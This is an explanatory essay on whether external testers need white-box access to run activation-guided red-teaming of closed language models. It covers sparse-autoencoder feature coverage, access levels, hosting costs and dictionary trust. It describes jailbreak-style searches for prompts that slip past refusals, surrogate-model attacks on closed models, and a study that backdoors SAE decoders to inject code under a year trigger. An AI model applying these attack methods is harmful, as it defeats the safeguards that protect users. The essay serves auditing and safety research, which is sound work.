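# White-box access as a precondition for activation-guided red-teaming by external testers

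## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find out how it fails. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the attack is usually text. The red-teamer tries to write prompts that draw out harmful or unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for a crime when the model was trained to refuse. People still do this by hand, but programs now do much of it.

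In activation-guided red-teaming, a program searches for prompts that make a model misbehave, guided by both the model's text output and its activations, the numbers it computes internally. Anyone with suitable hardware can read the activations of an open-weight model, because the developer has published its weights, the learned values that make up the model. A closed model's weights stay on servers the developer controls, and outsiders can only send text and receive text. The claim is therefore that external testers, meaning people or organizations outside the developer, cannot do activation-guided red-teaming on a closed model unless the developer gives them access to its internals. This claim rests on several premises, some much better supported than others.

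### Why a search needs a signal

Nobody can try every possible prompt, so an automated red-teamer works in rounds. It tests a batch, keeps the promising prompts, varies them and tests again. The obvious signal of which prompts are promising is the target model's own output. In *CART* (2026), for example, the result of each test helps to choose the next. At OpenAI, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) used the same approach on a far larger scale in *GPT-Red*. They trained a model to attack other models by sending an attack and revising it based on what the target did, without ever reading the target's activations.

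When the target model refuses nearly every prompt, its outputs give the tester little guidance. The tester sees the same refusal whether a prompt nearly got through or came nowhere close. *NeuronFuzz* (Xu, Roslan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a search guided by the model's activations. The search is designed for an evaluator who has the model's parameters, activations and gradients. A gradient measures how a small change in the input affects some quantity inside the model.

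The documentation of LLVM's *libFuzzer*, a tool for testing ordinary software, includes a toy program that illustrates the difficulty. The program crashes only if its input begins with "HI!". A tester who learns only whether the program crashed has to guess all three bytes at once, and a random guess succeeds about once in 16.8 million tries. If the tester also learns when each byte is right, they can find the bytes one at a time and should need fewer than 800 tries on average.

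Coverage-guided fuzzers supply that kind of hint. A fuzzer makes random changes to sample inputs, runs the program on each one and records which parts of the code ran. It keeps the inputs that reach new code for further changes and discards the rest. AFL++'s *Technical Details* reports that on GNU patch, a small utility for editing files, blind changes reached 265 distinct jumps between blocks of code, while the fuzzer's full coverage-guided method reached 2,597. Code coverage is little help with a neural network, as *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains, because the network often runs the same lines of code whatever the input, multiplying the same matrices by different numbers. The TensorFuzz tool uses activations instead, keeping an input if its activations are further than a set distance from those of the nearest earlier input it can find. Features that a second network extracts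 from the activations can be used in the same way, with each feature treated like a section of code.

### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector, or list of numbers, for every token. These vectors are called activations, and in real models each has thousands of entries. Suppose a tiny model has vectors with only four entries and receives the prompt "Tell a story in which a locksmith explains how to open a door without the key." At the last token, a middle layer computes the vector (4, 2, 3, 1).

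Nobody can tell anything from those four numbers by looking at them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network whose training teaches it to rewrite such a vector as a short list of active features. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, give a common form. The SAE multiplies the activation vector x by a matrix W and sets any negative result to zero, which yields a list of feature strengths, z = ReLU(xW). It then rebuilds the original vector as x̂ = zWᵀ. Training looks for the W that minimizes

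‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term grows as the rebuilt vector differs more from the original. The second grows with the total strength of the features, so it pushes most of their strengths to zero. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each column of W is a feature, a direction in activation space that often matches a concept a person can name. An SAE's features form its dictionary, which normally has many more features than the vector has entries.

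Say the tiny model's dictionary has eight features. The locksmith prompt switches on three of them.

| Direction of the feature | Strength | Concept a person might name |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½, ½, ½) | 5 | request for instructions |
| (½, −½, ½, −½) | 2 | locks and keys |
| (½, ½, −½, −½) | 1 | fiction |

Multiplying each direction by its strength and adding the three results gives (4, 2, 3, 1) again. The other five features have strength zero. A real SAE rebuilds its vectors only approximately. The names in the last column are a researcher's guesses, based on the texts that activate each feature.

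Feature coverage is the share of a dictionary's features that a set of prompts has activated at least once, where a feature is active if its strength exceeds some threshold. (Li and colleagues use a feature's highest strength at any token in the text.) Suppose the other tokens of the locksmith prompt activate no additional features, so coverage is three eighths. The program tries two variations, and the model refuses the original prompt and both variations. The first variation changes the locksmith to a burglar and activates the same three features, so coverage does not change and the search drops the variation. The second asks for the story in French and activates a fourth feature, so coverage rises to four eighths and the search keeps the variation. A tester who saw only the refusals would have had no reason to prefer the French prompt.

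A new feature is a sign of novelty, but a novel prompt, such as the French one, may be harmless. A coverage-guided search therefore still needs something to judge the outputs. Feature coverage also has uses outside red-teaming. Li and colleagues restrict it to task-relevant features and use it to find gaps in training data.

Researchers were measuring coverage in neural networks before they applied SAEs to language models. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, which counts the individual neurons that a test set activates. High neuron coverage is easy to reach. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result in which 25 random images brought a classifier of handwritten digits close to full coverage. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *RACC* that most neurons in a language model carry information irrelevant to safety, so counting them all introduces noise. They instead take the activations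 that a small set of harmful prompts produces, find the main directions along which those activations vary, and measure coverage over these directions. This method requires access to the activations but not an SAE.

### Three levels of access

The level of access determines what a tester learns from the locksmith prompt. With black-box access, the tester can only send inputs and see outputs, so they see just the refusal. Grey-box access adds information such as the probability the model gave to each token, or its raw chain of thought, the working text that some models produce before they answer. With white-box access, meaning access to activations, gradients or weights, the tester can read (4, 2, 3, 1) and, given the dictionary, the three features.

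Writers on auditing define these levels of access differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) both list neuron activations among the things that grey-box access can include. But in their table of the techniques each level permits, Casper and colleagues show techniques that need weights or activations as unavailable with grey-box access. For activation-guided search, it is more useful to count activations as white-box, because this separates testers who can read internal states from those who cannot.

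Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, where a tester can run any analysis on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. Hosted readings are a more limited arrangement, in which a system returns activations, or values computed from them, without releasing the weights.

### The argument in five premises

1. Activation-guided red-teaming steers its search by the model's internal states.
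2. A tester can read those states only where the weights run.
3. Feature coverage also needs a trained dictionary for the model under test.
4. Nothing visible from outside the model stands in for its internal states.
5. For closed models, developers control both the states and the dictionaries, and they seldom share either.

It follows that activation-guided red-teaming of closed models is something developers do themselves, or something others do on the developers' terms.

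Activation-guided red-teaming uses a model's internal states by definition, so the claim cannot establish that external testers are unable to red-team closed models. *CART* and *GPT-Red* both work from outputs, though OpenAI's attacker often has access to token probabilities as well.

Researchers in the field take the second premise for granted. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested neuron coverage on language models in *Antidote or Placebo?* and note that their target models have to be open source because the study looks at individual neurons. The premise concerns where the computation happens, not who may see the results. Xu and colleagues list an authorized third-party auditor as a possible user of their method. An auditor can satisfy the premise by visiting the developer's offices or by receiving readings from a model the developer hosts, and the weights stay with the developer in both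 cases.

Wei and colleagues show that only the variant of the method that counts SAE features needs a dictionary. This requirement makes the problem worse because, apart from the cost, training an SAE takes many activations from the model being tested.

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute, and whether it holds depends largely on what "stands in" means. A tester can run the search on a surrogate model, an open-weight model studied in place of the closed one, and then try the resulting prompts on the real target. Casper and colleagues themselves note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed this way. Those attacks worked, but they provided no readings of GPT-4's internals. The premise is therefore safe if a stand-in has to supply the same readings, but if it only has to produce the same failures, the premise is an empirical claim that may well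 be false for many of them.

The fifth premise describes current practice. Charnock and colleagues report that developers often restrict external evaluators to black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought added. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that bespoke contracts govern access to non-public information and that the public rarely sees their terms. A different contract or a law could make the premise false without any change in the technology.

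### Necessary, sufficient and worth having

If the premises hold, access to activations is necessary for this kind of testing but far from sufficient. The tester also needs a program that writes good candidate prompts, a reliable judge of the outputs, computing time and, for feature coverage, a dictionary that captures the relevant concepts.

The five premises do not address whether the access is worth having. Someone could accept all of them and still think that external testers should spend their effort on black-box search. They could cite Ren and colleagues, who found that neuron coverage tracked the diversity of a test set but barely separated inputs that cause errors from inputs with harmless noise.

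Casper and colleagues gave the first full statement of the case that access does matter, at a time when all publicly known external audits of leading systems had been black-box. Their thesis is broader than the argument above, since it covers every use of a model's internals as well as documents, code and training data. It is also stronger, because they hold that access is necessary for a rigorous audit, while the five premises make it necessary for one method. Their central reason is that the space of possible inputs is too vast to understand from input-output pairs, so black-box auditors rely on rules of thumb to choose inputs and miss failures that ordinary test sets do not trigger. They add that internals can supply evidence that a problem is absent. For example, if an auditor worries that a model panders to a user's politics, black-box tests can only accumulate examples in which it did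 not. It would be much better evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether the user was conservative or liberal. They call access "necessary but not sufficient for rigor".

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, start from black-box access, which they consider the minimum any auditor should get. They note that it yields evidence clearly about the system's behavior, allows the same audit to work on systems with quite different internals, and costs less. They grant that it is not always enough, but consider full access to the development pipeline often unnecessary. They propose treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which one first fixes the claim to be tested and the error rates to be tolerated, then works out what evidence, and so what further access, the test requires.

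The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and they differ mostly because they concern different kinds of questions. Cen and Alur's main case study is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, where the auditor knows in advance what to measure and can measure it from outputs. Red-teamers, by contrast, look for failures that nobody has yet described. Black-box access is weakest for that task, so the case for reading activations is stronger there, provided that the readings lead testers to failures they would otherwise have missed.

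## What a tester must be able to read from the model

A model's internal states arise only where its weights run, and according to the second premise, a tester can read them only there. But a search that uses these states has several steps, and only one of them needs the weights. The host is whoever runs the model, which for a closed model is the developer or a cloud company the developer has hired.

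### One round of the search

Suppose a tester working from the locksmith prompt wants to try the French version. A round of coverage-guided search then goes as follows.

1. The tester rewrites the prompt. This takes a program that varies text, and nothing from the target model.
2. The host runs the model on the new prompt, which requires the weights.
3. The host copies out the activations of one layer, one vector for each token.
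4. The host or the tester encodes each vector with the SAE. Whoever does this needs the raw activations and the matrix W that turns them into feature strengths.
5. The host or the tester compares each strength with a threshold and lists the features that exceed it. This takes the feature strengths but no longer the activations behind them.
6. The host or the tester checks the list against a record of the features that earlier prompts activated, and counts the new ones.
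7. The tester keeps the prompt if the count is above zero and drops it otherwise. A single number is enough for that.

The host can give the tester the output of step 3, 4, 5 or 6. A tester who receives raw activations can encode them with any dictionary that fits the layer, and try another later. A tester who receives feature strengths can still choose the threshold, look up what the French prompt's new feature seems to represent, and ignore features unrelated to safety. A tester who receives only the count learns that the French prompt activated one new feature, but not which one. In that case, the host has to keep a separate record for each tester, and the tester has to trust the host about the dictionary, the threshold and the record.

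The tester can decide whether to keep a prompt before the model writes an answer. Xu and colleagues score their candidates during prefill, when the model processes the prompt, before it produces any text. This saves a lot of computation, because a model writes its answer one token at a time. A coverage search can do the same if it counts only features that are active on the prompt's tokens, but it then misses features that become active only while the model is answering. The tester also still needs answers to at least some of the prompts to find out whether the model misbehaves.

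### Feature coverage as a formula

Let P be a set of prompts, m the number of features in the dictionary and t the threshold. Write zᵢ(p, j) for the strength of feature i at token j of prompt p. Feature coverage is then

C(P) = |{ i : zᵢ(p, j) > t for some token j of some prompt p in P }| / m

The vertical bars give the number of features in the set. Ren and colleagues give a more general form that fits most measures of this kind. The tester divides the network into units, scores each unit by how well the test set covers it, and averages the scores. In feature coverage, the units are features and every score is 1 or 0.

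A feature counts if it is strong at even one token. Ren and colleagues instead average each neuron's activation over all the tokens of an input, which gives steadier numbers but can hide a brief activation. If a feature has strength 5 at one token of a 500-token prompt and zero everywhere else, its average is 0.01, which almost any threshold would exclude.

Adding a prompt never lowers feature coverage, and the order of the prompts doesn't affect the total, so a tester needs to record only one bit per feature. Some other measures are much less convenient. NLC, which Ren and colleagues also tested, tracks how the neurons in a layer vary together, so its record for a layer of 8,192 neurons is a table with about 67 million entries. NLC can also fall when someone adds inputs that resemble the existing ones. A variant called NLC+ ignores inputs that would lower the score, but its result then depends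 on the order of the inputs.

The threshold strongly affects both coverage and which prompts the search keeps. The locksmith prompt's three active features have strengths 5, 2 and 1, so coverage is three eighths at a threshold of 0, two eighths at 1.5 and one eighth at 4. If the new feature in the French version has a strength of 0.8, the search keeps that version at a threshold of 0.5 and drops it at 1.

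Ren and colleagues measured the same effect using neurons instead of SAE features. They ran 5,000 correctly classified test inputs through each of several models and computed coverage at three thresholds.

| Threshold | Llama-2 | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 96.6% | 100% |
| 0.50 | 60.3% | 99.9% |
| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% |

At the lowest threshold, the test inputs had already activated every neuron the study counted in BERT, an older and smaller language model, so a search that started from those inputs would find no new neurons. A high threshold leaves more to discover, but the search then discards prompts that activate a relevant feature only weakly. Li and colleagues used coverage to generate training data for a detector of toxic text and found that a middle range worked best. The detector improved as they raised the threshold from 1 to 2, and got worse at 4, where too few features remained.

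Those values do not carry over to other models. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (Joshi, Cintas and Speakman, 2025) reports that the typical strength of an active feature differs between model families. It sets the size of each change to a feature in proportion to the average strength of active features on ordinary text. A tester reading features could set t in proportion to the same average, but would need to get it from the host or take enough readings to estimate it.

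The same prompts can also give different coverage figures at different layers, because each layer needs its own dictionary. Joshi and colleagues note that the right size for a change can vary from layer to layer, so the threshold may have to vary too. Li and colleagues add that features from any single layer may not be enough for complex reasoning, which can depend on several layers working together.

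Testers also choose the denominator. Li and colleagues divide by the number of relevant features that a reference collection of texts activates, instead of by m, which changes the percentage but not which prompts activate new features. Coverage figures from two testers are comparable only if both used the same dictionary, layer, threshold and denominator.

### How much data has to leave the host

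Suppose the layer's vectors have 8,192 entries, each a 16-bit (two-byte) number. The SAE's dictionary has 65,536 features, and exactly 64 are active at each token. For a 500-token prompt, the host could send any of the following.

| What the host sends | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations of one layer | 500 tokens × 8,192 entries × 2 bytes | 8.2 MB |
| Strengths of the active features | 500 tokens × 64 features × 4 bytes | 128 kB |
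| Map of the features seen so far | 65,536 features × 1 bit | 8 kB |
| Count of new features | one whole number | a few bytes |

In the second row, two of the four bytes store the feature's number in the dictionary and two store its strength. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) gives a calculated size of about 1.97 GB for vectors of the same width over 1,500 tokens and 80 layers. That is 8.2 MB for 500 tokens at one layer, which agrees with the first row.

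For a search of 10,000 such prompts, the raw activations take up 82 GB, the feature strengths 1.3 GB, and the counts a few tens of kilobytes. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at the same precision, but the host does not have to send them. A tester can therefore read coverage without having the weights, as long as someone who has them runs the model and passes on a reading. The size of a reading does not measure how much it reveals about the model.

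Either the host or the tester could do the encoding. The matrix W in this example has 8,192 × 65,536 entries, or about 1.1 GB, which fits on an ordinary graphics card. If the tester has the dictionary, the host can send raw activations for the tester to encode. If the developer wants to keep the dictionary or the activations private, the host has to do the encoding and needs GPU memory for it.

### Searches that need more than coverage

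*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) surveys 20 methods that work with a model's internals and sorts them by whether they only read the model's state, write to it, or write to it only when a condition holds. Extracting SAE features only involves reading, as do most forms of activation-guided search, though they differ in what they read.

| What guides the search | What it requires from the model | Least the host could send |
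|---|---|---|
| Outputs alone | Text, sometimes token probabilities | The text |
| Feature coverage | Activations of one layer, plus a dictionary for that layer | A count of new features |
| Neuron coverage | Activations of individual neurons | A count of new neurons |
| Coverage of neuron ranges | The same, plus each neuron's lowest and highest value on the training data | A count of new intervals |
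| Value probe | Average activations of one layer for each turn of a conversation | One score per turn |
| Gradients | Activations, plus gradients with respect to the input | A gradient for each prompt |
| Steering | The ability to change activations while the model runs | The altered answer |

In range coverage, the tester divides each neuron's normal range into intervals and counts how many the test set reaches. Ren and colleagues describe versions that take the range from the model's training data. An external tester would have to get the ranges from the developer or estimate them from other text.

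A value probe guides the search by predicting bad behavior instead of measuring novelty. In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) search through conversations in which one model plays the user and tries to draw bad behavior out of another. After each turn, they average the target's activations at one layer over all the tokens of the user's message and the reply. The probe takes a weighted sum of these averages, using fixed weights, and the resulting score estimates how badly the target will behave in this turn and later ones. The search produces eight continuations at each turn and keeps the four with the highest scores.

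To use the method through an API, the interface through which programs send a model requests, a tester needs the API to return the probe's score as well as text. The score is a single number, which a host that held the probe could compute and return with each reply. Jao and Lampinen write that their method suits open-weight models and laboratories that audit their own, and does not work on a model that outsiders can reach only through an API, which is true when the API returns only text. To train the probe, the tester needs an average activation vector for every turn in a large set of conversations, about 16 kB per turn at the width in the example. The conversations can come from tests of a smaller or older model, but the target still has to process them to supply the activations.

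Gradients are harder to obtain. Xu and colleagues' search relies on them, although it never changes anything inside the model. To compute a gradient, the host has to work backwards through the layers after the model has processed the prompt, and software for serving models to customers normally only runs forwards. In the example, the full gradient with respect to the input is as large as the raw activations of one layer. A host could provide gradients as a service without releasing the weights, but this would require building more than coverage does.

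Steering requires write access. Joshi and colleagues encode the activations with an SAE, increase the strengths of the features that match a topic, convert the result back into an activation vector and let the model continue. The output depends heavily on the size of the increase. When they steered a model with a feature for dogs, half the standard strength gave a hint of barking, the standard strength gave dog words mixed with stray characters, and double the strength gave a jumble. A red-teamer could use steering to see how a model behaves when its refusal features, for example, are weak. However, there may be no prompt that puts the model in that state, so the red-teamer still has to find a prompt that reproduces any failure seen under steering.

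A tester does not need the weights to steer the model either, since the host can apply the change. In the examples on the package page of *vllm-lens*, a tool for open-weight models, the user steers the model by adding an argument to an ordinary request for text, and the reply includes the activations. A host that wants to let testers read activations but not steer would have to block that argument.

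### Serving tools and what they slow down

Companies usually run large models on an inference engine, software that processes many users' requests together to keep the GPUs busy. vLLM, a popular open-source engine, does not normally let users read or change a model's activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a plug-in that adds both functions. A configuration file lists what to capture, such as the layers and token positions, so a host could use it to fix in advance what a tester may read. The plug-in can also average the activations before returning them. Ko and colleagues report only a small slowdown while the model generates text, but warn that capturing too many activations can make the engine much less usable.

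The older research tools are slow because they stop at a layer to run their own code, which prevents the engine from using one of its main shortcuts. The engine normally records a sequence of GPU operations once and then replays it without waiting for the central processor. Blum and colleagues measured the average time between generated tokens while different tools changed the activations at a single layer. That time grew by 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two libraries that researchers use to study models. It grew by 1.2% with OrigaMI, Blum and colleagues' own system, which builds the extra operations into the recorded sequence.

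Running an SAE inside the engine takes more computation, because each token has to pass through a very large matrix. In OrigaMI, an SAE on one layer lengthened the wait between tokens by 2.6% to 9.1%, depending on the model, and SAEs on five layers lengthened it by 13.5% to 42.8%. SAEs also use memory that could serve other users. On a model with 70 billion parameters, five SAEs occupied 11.5 GB on each of four GPUs, reducing the number of requests the engine could handle at once from about 50 to about 35. OrigaMI can switch the SAEs off and free the memory while the model keeps running, so a host could load them only during tests.

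Another option is to send the raw activations to the tester, as *vLLM-Lens* does. Its developers found it about 20% slower than plain vLLM when it returned one layer's activations for every token from a 30-billion-parameter model. They also used it to run three lie-detection probes over 371 samples on Kimi-K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, in less than four and a half minutes on four machines. The tool reads only the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its result. That is enough to measure feature coverage with an SAE that takes the residual stream as input, but not for measures that count individual neurons within a layer.

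A model of this size does not fit on one GPU, so its calculations run on several. Desai and colleagues collect activations from every layer in the same pass that generates the text. With an 8-billion-parameter model on four GPUs, 500 tokens took 20 seconds, compared with 833 seconds for an earlier method that ran the model again for each layer. Their system also handles a 70-billion-parameter model.

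*Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* describes how Goodfire engineers modified an inference server and collected 3 billion activations in one night from Kimi K2 Thinking, another trillion-parameter model. If each activation is the vector for one token, a coverage search would need 6 million prompts of 500 tokens to use as many. Neuronpedia, a public website where people can explore the internals of models, also offers activations and steering, using software that Lin (2026) released in *Introducing: interp-engine*.

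The published speed measurements come from open-weight models, and developers of closed models may use quite different engines. But those developers can already read activations while serving customers. Blum and colleagues cite a Google study of probes used to detect misuse in the public version of Gemini, and an Anthropic study that evaluated probes on real traffic to its models. Letting an outsider run code inside the engine is harder. OrigaMI does not strictly separate the memory of different add-ons or fully check the safety of user-supplied code, and its developers say a production system would need to do both. A host could avoid most of that risk by writing the code itself and offering testers a fixed set of readings.

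## The dictionary: who can train one and who can check it

Under the third premise, feature coverage needs a dictionary trained for the model under test. Training a dictionary takes far more activations than using one, so a tester may have enough access to run a search but not to train the dictionary it depends on. That tester has to get a dictionary from the developer, train one on the developer's machines, or search without one.

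### How to train a dictionary

Training takes three steps.

1. Someone runs the model on a large and varied body of text and records one layer's activation vector for every token.
2. A training program feeds these vectors to the SAE in batches. After each batch it adjusts the SAE's weights, so that the SAE learns to rebuild the vectors accurately from few features.
3. A person or another language model looks at the texts that activate each feature and gives the feature a label.

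The SAE described earlier used one matrix for both encoding and decoding. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use separate matrices, and add a constant vector b to each step:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function σ sets a feature's strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, which the SAE learns separately for each feature. In its basic form, training minimizes the average over all tokens of

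‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where ‖z‖₀ is the number of active features. Each active feature therefore adds λ to the loss, however strong it is. Other SAEs fix the number instead. Those in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release by the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, keep only the 50 or 100 strongest features at each token.

In the locksmith example, the vector was (4, 2, 3, 1) and "locks and keys" was one of three active features. Without that feature, the SAE would rebuild the vector as (3, 3, 2, 2), with a squared error of 4. Using the feature removes this error but adds λ to the loss on this token, so it lowers the total whenever λ is less than 4.

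Researchers often label a feature by giving a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and asking for a short description. McDougall and colleagues test these descriptions by asking a model which texts in a shuffled set activate the feature. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that such a label describes when a feature is active, but not what it does to the model. They looked for features whose weights point to a coherent group of tokens, such as "trust", "distrust" and "mistrust". At the cutoffs they chose, only about a quarter of the features in two Gemma 2 models qualified. A tester can count features without labels, but needs labels to tell which new features matter for safety.

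### How large the job is

Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters and, as before, activation vectors with 8,192 two-byte entries. One billion tokens then produce 16.4 TB of activations at a single layer. An SAE with 65,536 features has two matrices of 8,192 × 65,536 entries each, or about 1.07 billion parameters in total.

Most of the computation goes into running the model. By a common rule of thumb, processing a token takes two operations per model parameter, and training on a token takes six. Running the 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations, and training the SAE on the resulting activations takes less than a twentieth of that.

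| Task | Tokens | Raw activations from one layer |
|---|---|---|
| Train a dictionary | 1 billion | 16.4 TB |
| Search with 10,000 prompts of 500 tokens | 5 million | 82 GB |
| Measure reconstruction error | 150,000 | 2.5 GB |

If a host let a tester read the activations of 5 million tokens a week, the tester could run one such search every week but would need almost four years to collect a billion tokens.

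The developer can solve this problem by training the dictionary itself and giving the tester either the file or the feature strengths. Alternatively, the tester can train the dictionary on the developer's machines, using its own code and choice of texts, and leave the activations there. This uses more of the developer's computing time but lets the tester decide which subjects the training text covers.

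### Dictionaries for open-weight models

Outsiders already train dictionaries for models whose weights are public. Neuronpedia lists SAEs that individual researchers trained for recent open-weight models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. *REINS-SAE*, which accompanies an EMNLP 2026 paper, has a dictionary of 20,480 features for each of the 32 layers of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model.

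A few months earlier, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for chat versions of Qwen3. The researchers work at Alibaba, but they used a public collection of educational web text and 14 GPUs, which an outside laboratory could also obtain. Qwen-Scope relied on the company's own pretraining data and covers every layer of seven models, with 32,000 to 128,000 features per dictionary.

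Google's Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters, and its largest dictionaries have about a million features. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the whole release involved about 110 petabytes of stored data and over a trillion SAE parameters. For its predecessor, *Gemma Scope* (2024), Google trained more than 400 SAEs on 4 to 16 billion tokens each, using over a fifth of GPT-3's training compute. A tester needs much less, because these releases cover every layer of several models, often at several dictionary sizes.

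Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of models, trained an SAE on 3 billion activations from a single layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, which gives a better idea of the resources one dictionary for a very large model requires. The activations took up about 33 TB after compression. At Goodfire's reported speed, collecting them takes 480 GPU-hours, or six hours on ten machines with eight GPUs each. Goodfire also announced two public SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, in *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*. Goodfire developed neither model, so outsiders can train a dictionary at this scale, and for a closed model they lack only the activations.

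Dictionaries for smaller models need less training data. Goodfire considers tens of millions of tokens enough, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) includes experiments with Gemma 2 2B SAEs trained on about 50 million.

### Whether a supplied dictionary can be trusted

A tester who accepts a dictionary from the developer relies on the organization under test for part of the measuring equipment. Ahlers, Passon and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that an SAE file can carry hidden behavior. They altered only the decoder, which turns feature strengths back into an activation vector, and left the encoder and the language model untouched. The change takes effect when someone inserts the SAE into the running model and the rebuilt vector replaces the original. The model then adds an unrequested line to the code it writes.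 Ahlers and colleagues chose a harmless line that prints "Hello World".

They tried this on 139 programming tasks, at each layer of three models. The median success rate across layers was 92.4% for Gemma 3 4B, 87.8% for Qwen3 1.7B and 88.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. With the original SAEs, the line never appeared. A second version was meant to add the line if the prompt gave the year as 2024 but not if it gave 2023. At one layer of Gemma, it behaved correctly for both years on 98.6% of the tasks, but the three models' medians across layers were between 9% and 14%, so this kind of trigger is still unreliable.

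The usual quality scores would not reliably have revealed the altered SAEs. Across the nine that Ahlers and colleagues examined, reconstruction error rose by at most 4.2%, and the average number of active features barely changed. But for one Qwen SAE, a measure of how well the model still predicts text with the SAE inserted fell from 76.8% to 60.5%.

This attack does not corrupt a coverage search, because the search uses only the encoder, which still gives the same feature strengths for the same activations. But testers who steer the model through the SAE could blame the model for behavior that came from the decoder.

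Someone trying to mislead a coverage search would have to interfere with the encoder, for example by removing a feature or raising its threshold so that it never becomes active. Ahlers and colleagues did not test this. Such tampering would be hard to notice from average scores, because a missing feature affects only the tokens on which it would have been active. In the locksmith example, removing "locks and keys" leaves 4 of the vector's squared length of 30 unexplained, or 13%. If the feature is active at one token in 100,000, and the vectors are of similar length, the average unexplained share rises by about 0.00013 percentage points.

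### Defects that need no bad intent

An honestly trained dictionary can lack the same feature because the concept is rare. If λ is 1, the "locks and keys" feature lowers the loss by 3 at the locksmith token. If the concept comes up once in a million tokens, the average loss falls by only 0.000003, and a dictionary of fixed size can lower it more by learning a common concept instead. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) reports that an SAE for images learned no dedicated feature for purple underparts, which very few of the bird photographs showed. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that larger ones capture, and they list measuring how much is missing as an open problem.

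This defect is especially important in red-teaming because the subjects that worry testers most, such as an uncommon poison, may be rare in ordinary training text. If the dictionary has no feature for the poison, a prompt that makes the model represent the poison can look the same as earlier prompts, so the search discards it.

Dictionaries also vary from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the random numbers that set an SAE's starting weights. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were the same across runs. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points to a mathematical reason, which is that the problem an SAE is trained to solve has no unique solution without further conditions on the dictionary.

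The disagreement is less serious than it looks from the 30% figure. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. They tend to lie in the same regions of activation space in every run, but each SAE divides those regions differently. Feature coverage weights every feature equally, however, so a search can spend much of its time collecting unstable ones. A tester with two dictionaries could count only the features that appear in both.

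A dictionary can also stop fitting when the developer trains the model further. McDougall and colleagues started from dictionaries for the base versions of Gemma 3 and adapted them to the chat versions using the chat models' own replies. They cite earlier work at DeepMind in which most features survived chat training. Ahlers and colleagues used base-model SAEs on a chat model without adapting them, and performance fell. Llama 3.1 8B solved 67.6% of the programming tasks on its own, but a median of 20.1% with an unaltered SAE inserted. The mismatch may not explain the whole drop, since inserting any SAE loses some information. A tester should still repeat the checks on a dictionary whenever the developer updates the model.

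### Checks a tester can run

The check that takes the fewest resources is measuring reconstruction error on texts the tester chooses. A standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which divides the SAE's average squared error by the error from always guessing the average vector. It is 0 for a perfect SAE and 1 for one that does no better than guessing the average. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this measure for 44 released SAEs, using 50,000 activations to calibrate and up to 100,000 more to evaluate. An external tester could do the same with the 2.5 GB listed in the table above.

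A few extremely large activations, often at the first token of a text, can distort the result. The Qwen team left such activations out of training but did not specify the exact cutoff, so an outsider cannot apply the same rule. The tester therefore needs both the SAE and an account of how the developer prepared the data. The texts should include plenty of material on the subjects the tester cares about, because averages hide missing features.

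The tester can run a more targeted check using known concepts. They write one set of prompts about picking locks, for example, and another about repairing taps, then look for features that are much stronger in the first set. If no feature separates the two, the dictionary probably has a gap there. Some features will separate them by chance, especially in a large dictionary. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* allows for this by subtracting the score of an untrained SAE of the same size. With write access, the tester can also steer the model with a feature found this way. He et al. found features that were active during refusals and showed that strengthening selected ones pushed Qwen3 models towards refusing.

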